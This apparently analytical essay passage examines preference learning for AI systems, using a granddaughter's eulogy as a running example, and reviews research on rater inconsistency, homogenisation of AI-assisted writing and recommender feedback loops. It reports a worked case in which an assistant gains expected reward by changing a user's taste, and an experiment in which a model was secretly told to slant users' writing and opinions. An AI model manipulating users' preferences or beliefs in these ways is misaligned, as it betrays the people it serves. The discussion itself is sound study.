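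The examples in the table come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people chat with models and score the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a person's scores for an identical reply were at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine preference. Because the sample included only inconsistent scores, it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The sorting also assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. That assumption may be wrong, because PRISM participants often scored several models' replies side by side, and they could reasonably give a plain greeting a lower score when a better one appeared next to it.

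To test the effect of rewording, the researchers used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to another version of it.

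### How many harm labels change

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters from the whole group and from its more consistent half, then compared the panels' majority votes, using a score of 50 as the threshold for harm.

The counts in the appendix don't obviously match the percentage. Using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Seventeen is 11.3% of 150, and the two counts together are 18.7%. Unless the analysis left out many prompts, removing the inconsistent raters seems to have changed about one label in nine rather than nearly one in five.

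It is also doubtful whether the measure identifies people without preferences. For this analysis, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A rater who scores every prompt about self-harm alike gets a low value and counts as consistent. But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who gives 5 to a question about protecting a friend and 95 to a request for methods could get a high value, even if she would give the same scores next week. The filter may therefore remove some of the most careful raters.

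Labels would also change less often in ordinary use than in this dataset, because its designers aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a few votes can easily change the result. The choice of raters still matters, since the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of raters differed by 13 points. But Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

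### Disagreement and the absence of a preference

Suppose four people rate how offensive a joke is, and rate it again a month later:

| Rater | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 88 |
| Ben | 20 | 22 |
| Carla | 90 | 20 |
| Dev | 20 | 90 |

After the first round, Ana and Carla look alike, and so do Ben and Dev. The second round suggests that Ana and Ben really disagree, while Carla and Dev have no settled view. Most preference datasets contain only a first round.

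Personalisation suits Ana and Ben because a system can learn a different standard for each of them, which it can't do for Carla and Dev. If nobody has a stable preference, the shrinkage formula gives a person's own record no weight, however many observations the system collects. A system that relied on each person's record anyway would be fitting noise.

The harm ratings show some real disagreement. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and that models fitted to individual raters predicted their judgments significantly better. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on their own, and about 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Much of the rest came from the prompts.

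Traits are even less useful for finding inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers would have to find these raters by asking some questions twice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

Asking twice also protects people with unusual tastes, because it compares each person's answers only with their own. The granddaughter would reject consolation both times, so her answers would be consistent, even though a check against the majority would flag her as an outlier.

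### What someone wants and what she gets wrong

A person can also repeat a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives a score to everything she might want, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, $\pi$:

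$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the granddaughter deletes every consoling line. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| No consolation | She does what gets her what she wants |
| Consolation | She always does the opposite of what would get it |
| Nothing either way | She deletes such lines out of habit |

More observations wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, wouldn't help either. Reversing both her wants and how she acts on them turns the table's first row into its second. The two reversals cancel, and a computer program needs hardly any extra code to describe them. The habit explanation may be the simplest of all, since it needs no account of her wants. A realistic description of a person, with all her biases, is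 probably much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

Their own example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he is playing confidently. Alice stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he'll win. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would seem to show which she wants, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly.

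Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and nobody can derive them from observation. The Bradley-Terry formula includes one, that people usually choose the answer they want more. This assumption rules out the perverse granddaughter and the one who acts from habit. But the formula treats errors as random, so it fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine because it sounds confident, the reward model will score that answer higher. Developers could add other assumptions, such as that choices made after some thought reveal preferences better than hurried ones, or that later regret is a sign of error.

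People constantly make assumptions like these about each other and often agree on the result. A language model has probably learned many of them from human writing, which makes the problem less severe in practice than the proof suggests. But common assumptions can be wrong about an unusual person. For example, many people believe that someone who refuses comfort is in denial. An assistant that had learned this might treat the granddaughter's steady dislike of consolation as an error and add a comforting line for her own good. It should give her explicit instruction more weight than a common belief about grief.

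### When the system changes the preference

A system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that training methods that treat wants as fixed can end up rewarding a system for changing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann had worked out a simple version of the incentive. Suppose the best plain eulogy an assistant can write satisfies the granddaughter 6 out of 10. If the assistant could get her used to stock phrases, it could write something that scored 10 by her new taste and 5 by her old one. And suppose the assistant gives a 30% chance to the idea that the new taste is what she really wanted all along. Changing her taste then has an expected score of

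$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 5 = 6.5$$

which beats 6. An assistant that maximises this score will change her taste, although it thinks the new taste is probably not what she wants.

Judging the assistant only by her original taste would remove this incentive, but also penalise an assistant that helped her come to enjoy poetry. Using her later taste instead would excuse manipulation. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining good behaviour when preferences change, and found that each either permitted influence people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious.

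Developers can also influence people's answers deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short stretches of driving in a simple game. Each move costs one point, each coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. If one car takes three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, while another takes three steps towards the goal and collects none, the first car is ahead so far, with −1 point against −3. But it has six more steps to go, so it will finish four points behind. Some algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people judge by the points so far, while others assume that people judge by how close each car came to the best possible play.

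The researchers tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumption. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, and so did training them to use a particular standard. Rewording the question alone had a significant effect in some cases. Training was less reliable when people had to apply the standard to a new game, perhaps because it tired them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is clear in a game with a fixed scoring rule but much harder to draw with eulogies. If a company trained its raters to count personal memories, their answers would become more uniform and would probably pass the consistency tests. Consistent answers are therefore only limited evidence that a preference is the rater's own.

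### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor target even when they are stable. A choice between two eulogies does not record the values behind it, such as honesty or loyalty, and a person may be unable to weigh those values on a single scale. Some preferences also should not be satisfied by anyone. They propose that developers align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards.

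For a writer of eulogies, the standards might be to ask the family what they want, follow their instructions, invent nothing and keep private matters private. These standards would serve the granddaughter better than a reward model trained on pooled votes. Whether the writer followed her instructions doesn't depend on whether eight out of ten raters like a comforting ending. The standards would also help where she has no preference. If she doesn't care about sentence rhythm, the assistant can use its own judgment, as a good speechwriter would.

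But somebody might also propose that eulogies should comfort the mourners. This standard would be worse for her than a vote, because the assistant could then treat her request as bad practice. Negotiation wouldn't necessarily protect her, since a village of 300 people is unlikely to be represented, and people who dislike consolation might lose the argument there too. If a grandmother asked for a eulogy that listed her faults, most people would call that disrespectful, and a standard of respect might stop the assistant from writing it.

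Aristotle's point about laws also applies to standards for a role, because they are general rules too. The proposal helps people with unusual needs if the standards cover how an assistant should find out and treat their wishes, but it may harm them if the standards define a good result. An assistant that has to follow the family's instructions still has to work out what the family wants, so the proposal doesn't entirely avoid the difficulties with preferences.

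### Deciding with drafts in hand

An assistant doesn't always need the user to have a preference already. The granddaughter needs a speech she is willing to read aloud on Saturday. The assistant can write a plain draft and a warmer one, and she can take lines from either, change them and come back the next day. She can recognise what fits a preference she already had, or she may form one now that she has something definite to think about. On points she doesn't care about, either version will do.

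Human speechwriters work this way too, and people don't generally take a client's wishes less seriously because she discovered them while reading a draft. Achen's reply to Converse also supports the method. A person with mixed views can edit a text to fit them, which she can't do with a yes-or-no question or a score out of 100.

The choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely defend something they didn't choose, so if the assistant shows her only a warm draft, she may come to think the warmth was her own idea. Showing her clearly different drafts in a random order would reduce this risk, as would letting her sleep on the decision. The assistant should also record only that she chose a plain ending for this eulogy, not that she dislikes emotional writing.

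This reply doesn't apply to the data that developers use for training. A paid rater who compares two eulogies for a stranger won't be at the funeral and has no reason to come back the next day with changes. The reply also works only where people can easily revise their choices. A patient choosing between two operations can't try one and then go back, so a doctor or an assistant has more reason to ask her again in different words before anyone acts on her answer.

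## What happens when many people rely on the same model

The granddaughter can compare her two drafts with each other, but not with the eulogies other families are writing with the same assistant. The assistant might improve each family's speech while making the speeches more alike.

If a village has ten families who each know two ways to open a eulogy, and no two families know the same ones, the village has 20 openings. Suppose an assistant then suggests the same five new openings to everyone, and people forget their own. Each family has five openings to choose from instead of two, but the village has five instead of 20. Slee (2009) produced the same pattern in a simulation with 48 customers and 48 products, based on a paper by Fleder and Hosanagar. Some recommendation systems in that paper gave every individual more variety while making the culture as a whole less varied.

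### Story ideas and autocomplete

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people each write a short story. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Lee (2026) reports in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean review of such studies, that stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. The least creative writers gained the most.

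The stories also became more alike. With one AI idea, average similarity rose by 10.7% of the range of scores for stories written alone, and with five ideas it rose by 8.9%. If those scores ran from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, the larger increase would be about 0.01, too small to notice from reading two stories. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies still find that writers who use AI become more alike.

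The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He which suggests that post-training contributes to this sameness. People wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The essays written with GPT-3 were about as varied as those written alone, but the essays written with InstructGPT were less varied. The difference came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied, and people's own sentences stayed as varied as before.

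Relying on the same model can also move one group's writing towards another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures, with or without AI autocomplete. By Lee's account, the suggestions saved the Americans more time and shifted the Indians' style towards Western writing. 刘 (2026) adds in *AI与人*, a Chinese report on Nature's feature *Bland new world* (2026), that writing also became more similar within each country and that descriptions of festivals such as Diwali became generic.

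This resembles the granddaughter's problem with the greeting. An Indian writer could describe what her family does at Diwali, but the suggestion appears first and is good enough to accept. The experiment shows how suggestions change a text, but not whether people keep writing that way without them.

### How large the effect is

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who created things with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, didn't explain the increase. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives the pooled effect as $d = 0.334$, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI group would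 exceed one from the other group about 59% of the time.

The effect was larger when the task limited what people could write about than when they could think freely. A eulogy has a fixed subject and occasion, so it may be one of the kinds of writing more vulnerable to this effect.

Two randomly chosen texts become more alike, on average, when a larger share of writers use the same AI assistant, but not when the number of writers grows and the share stays the same. If 10% of writers use the assistant, both texts in a random pair will come from users 1% of the time. At 50% the figure is 25%, and at 90% it is 81%. Lee's argument that a small effect becomes large when hundreds of millions of people use a few models is therefore true only in a limited sense. Experiments usually give the assistant to everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so they estimate the difference between a society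 where everyone uses it and one where nobody does.

Some evidence suggests that the sameness lasts. Lee describes a study that combined 419,344 academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's release with a seven-day experiment. When people lost access to the AI, their creativity scores fell sharply, but the similarity of their content was still rising months later. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the papers, because academic writing could have changed for other reasons.

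If the granddaughter writes the eulogy herself and an assistant polishes it, her story about the stove will probably survive, but her way of telling it may not. Zhivar Sourati's group studied over 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025). Rewriting by a language model mostly kept the content but reduced the variance in writing complexity between writers by 21% to 50%, which is an 11% to 29% drop in standard deviation. According to Nature Asia, the models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which developers have since replaced, so the size of the effect may have changed.

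### A model of writers and their assistants

Most experiments are too short to show what happens when people learn from an assistant that also learns from them. In July 2026, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* offered a mathematical model of this process. It represents a person's style as a set of proportions, such as how often she uses certain words or constructions. At each step, author $i$ moves from her current style $p_i$ towards a mixture of the style she prefers, $r_i$, and the assistant's style, $q_i$:

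$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\big[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q_i^t\big]$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how quickly she changes, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly she conforms to the assistant. The assistant may then change as well:

$$q_i^{t+1} = \beta\,q_i^t + (1-\beta)\big[\rho\,p_i^{t+1} + (1-\rho)\,\bar p^{\,t+1}\big]$$

The assistant keeps a share $\beta$ of its old style and takes the rest from people's writing. The parameter $\rho$ sets how much it learns from its own user rather than from the average style of all authors, $\bar p$. If $\beta = 1$, the assistant stays fixed. If $\rho = 0$, everyone has the same updated assistant, and if $\rho = 1$, each assistant learns only from its own user.

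Suppose the granddaughter wants 90% of her funeral speeches to end plainly, her neighbour wants 30%, and the assistant starts at 10%. Both women conform halfway ($\lambda = 0.5$). With a fixed assistant and $\alpha = 0.2$, the granddaughter's share falls from 90% to 82%, then to about 76%, and eventually to 50%. The table shows each woman's eventual share with each kind of assistant.

| Assistant | Granddaughter's plain endings | Neighbour's plain endings | Gap |
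|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Shared and fixed | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Shared and updated | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Personalised, $\rho = 2/3$ | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45 points |
| Personalised, $\rho = 1$ | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

Updating the shared assistant moves it towards what the two women prefer, but they end up just as alike. The paper proves this for any population whose members conform equally. With a shared assistant, fixed or updated, the gap between two people shrinks to $1-\lambda$ times the gap between their preferences. Personalisation widens the remaining gap by a factor of $1/(1-\rho\lambda)$.

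Diversity therefore survives if people have different preferences and keep giving them some weight, but disappears if everyone conforms completely to the same fixed assistant. In a simulation of 100 authors with personalised assistants, the measure of diversity tripled from 0.057 to 0.171 as $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the settings for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts.

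The optimistic part of this result depends on each person's preferred style $r_i$ never changing. Suppose instead that each year the women's preferences move 10% of the way towards how they actually write. With a shared assistant and $\lambda = 0.5$, the gap between their preferences would shrink by 5% a year and halve in about 14 years. With fully personal assistants it wouldn't shrink at all. The model also leaves out books, neighbours and everything else that affects how people write.

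The paper then lets people choose how much to conform. In its simplest case, everyone gets the same benefit $b$ from sounding clear and polished, pays the same cost $c$ for departing from her own style, and puts the same value $\theta$ on differing from others. If $b$ is more than twice $\theta$, the level people choose and the level that would be best for the group are

$$\lambda_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}$$

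With $b = 3$ and $c = \theta = 1$, people conform by two thirds when one half would be best. They conform too much because each writer, when deciding how much to conform, ignores how her distinctiveness helps other people's writing stand out. If nobody values being different ($\theta = 0$), the chosen level of conformity equals the best level, and conformity is just useful standardisation.

The model also implies that as other people conform and drop their quirks, the style of someone who refuses to conform differs less from theirs. That is doubtful for a eulogy, since a plain one may stand out among 50 comforting ones.

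### Recommendation that feeds on its own results

A similar loop could affect what people buy, watch and eat. Leek (2026) argues in *Temperature Zero for Culture* that the more algorithms learn about individuals, the more alike people's surroundings become. Her simulation starts with 40 almost equally popular options, such as cuisines. An algorithm predicts what people want, shows them more of it, records what they pick and updates its prediction. Within a few dozen rounds, one option dominates.

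The result depends heavily on how the algorithm uses its predictions. Suppose 52% of people have picked café A and 48% café B, and from then on everyone goes where the app sends them. If the app sends people to each café in proportion to its share of past visits, the expected split stays at 52 to 48. If it favours the leader by sending people in proportion to the squares of those shares, A's share rises to 54%, then 58%, and passes 99% after six rounds. An app that sometimes showed people the less popular café at random could learn that they liked it just as much.

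Leek instead argues that the collapse happens because an algorithm trained on squared error pulls people towards the crowd whenever it is uncertain about them, and that more data can't prevent this. But as with shrinkage, more data about a person normally reduces the pull. If a recommender has data showing that one customer loves Georgian food, it can rank a Georgian restaurant first for her and a burger chain first for her neighbour. The loop Leek describes would work even if the algorithm had no data about individuals, so it doesn't show that personalisation causes sameness.

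Leek mapped 18,000 food places onto London's 640 high streets and compared the streets' mixes of cuisines. On average, two streets shared almost half their food profile. The quarter of streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive. She reports about 60,000 pairs of streets, but 640 streets would make over 204,000 pairs, so the comparison seems to cover only about 350 streets.

She attributes some of the similarity to how chains choose sites. The bakery chain Gail's uses an AI system that learns from its existing shops to predict where another might succeed. Map apps may add to the effect. Hackaday's *Google Maps Killed The Restaurant Star* (2026) describes her earlier finding that Google Maps favours places people already visit and talk about, so a new restaurant without reviews struggles to attract the visitors who would write them.

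The street data come from a single point in time, so they can't establish that algorithms caused the similarity. In Reyburn's *Why does culture feel so monotonous?*, Leek says one London street was once culturally diverse, but her comparison includes no earlier map. Chains would also make streets more alike however their sites were chosen, because two branches of Subway sell the same food. The complaint also predates the current technology. Klan Kosova's *Ne tashmë jetojmë në 'qytete klonesh'* cites a 2004 British survey that classed 41% of the towns it studied as "clone towns", where chains had replaced local shops.

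The effect of algorithms is hard to separate from other causes. *Are "algorithms" making us boring?* (Read) makes this point about Iceland's tourist boom after 2010, which some people credit to Instagram. A volcanic eruption had put the country in the news that year, and a new public-private body had started marketing it. *Is the modern economy a bit… samey?* (Harford, 2026) suggests that people may prefer a reliable chain to the risk of a bad independent restaurant. A better test would compare similar streets before and after chains began using site-selection software, or have an app randomly show some users a wider range of places.

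The feedback loop is still a risk for any system that trains on its own results. In Matz and colleagues' study, the agents that treated their own picks as evidence of a person's taste also narrowed that person's choices.

### How people resist sameness

People sometimes resist a shared default. 刘 reports that more and more users avoid words and sentence patterns that sound machine-made, so that readers won't think a machine wrote their text. This may limit the spread of particular phrases, but it doesn't bring back a custom that somebody left out. People who have always written in a way that now sounds like AI may also feel they have to give up part of their own style.

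The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, whom 刘 also cites, points out that globalisation has reduced the number of languages while new cultures keep forming on a smaller scale. An online group can develop its own jokes and vocabulary within weeks, perhaps with an assistant's help. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone will end up the same, though a new online group doesn't replace the village's funeral greeting.

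Users can also give an AI model samples of their own writing or describe their background, which is like raising $\rho$ in the monoculture model. This takes effort, and it works only if the AI model follows the samples. Sourati's group found that rewriting reduced variety across a range of prompts, so a brief request to keep the writer's voice may not be enough.

The best evidence that people can use AI without writing alike comes from a randomised experiment by Jo and Raghavan, which Lee describes. Participants rewarded for writing differently from everyone else produced more varied texts than those rewarded for writing well. They used AI no less, but they copied fewer of its sentences and used it more selectively, to expand ideas, proofread or revise parts of a text. A teacher or competition judge could offer a similar reward, but a grieving family has no such incentive and may have only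 two evenings to write.

### When a person stops asking

So far, the granddaughter's needs have gone unmet because a system lacked information or used it badly. When many people rely on the same model, she may also stop expressing those needs. In a 2020 experiment described by The Stanford Daily, people wrote shorter and more predictable photo captions with predictive text than without it. When it suggested "man", they often accepted the word instead of typing "hitter" or "baseball player", leaving out a detail they could see in the photo.

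In The Brighter Side of News' *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think*, Sourati similarly says that chatbot users often accept a suggestion that seems "good enough" instead of writing their own. He adds that people who don't use chatbots may feel pressure to write like those who do, because the common style comes to seem more credible. The granddaughter could drop the greeting without using an assistant herself, if all the other speeches at the last five funerals left it out.

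Suggestions may also change what people think. In an experiment that 刘 describes, researchers secretly told a model to favour or oppose social media while it helped people write. The model's slant affected what they wrote and still influenced their opinions when they were surveyed weeks later.

Such cases would look like successes in an assistant's records. If the granddaughter accepts the comforting paragraph because she is tired, the system records a satisfied user. A personalised assistant may then learn that she likes comforting text and produce more of it. Developers could reduce this error by giving less weight to words she accepted than to words she typed.

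To find out whether people have stopped expressing a need, researchers would have to see what they write without help. They could randomly give some people an assistant for a year and then ask everyone to write a speech alone. If the assisted group left out more local customs, the researchers could play them a recording of an old village funeral and ask whether they wanted any of its customs in their own speeches. People who immediately asked for a custom still wanted it, while those who found it odd may have changed their minds, and the experiment couldn't settle whether that change was a loss.
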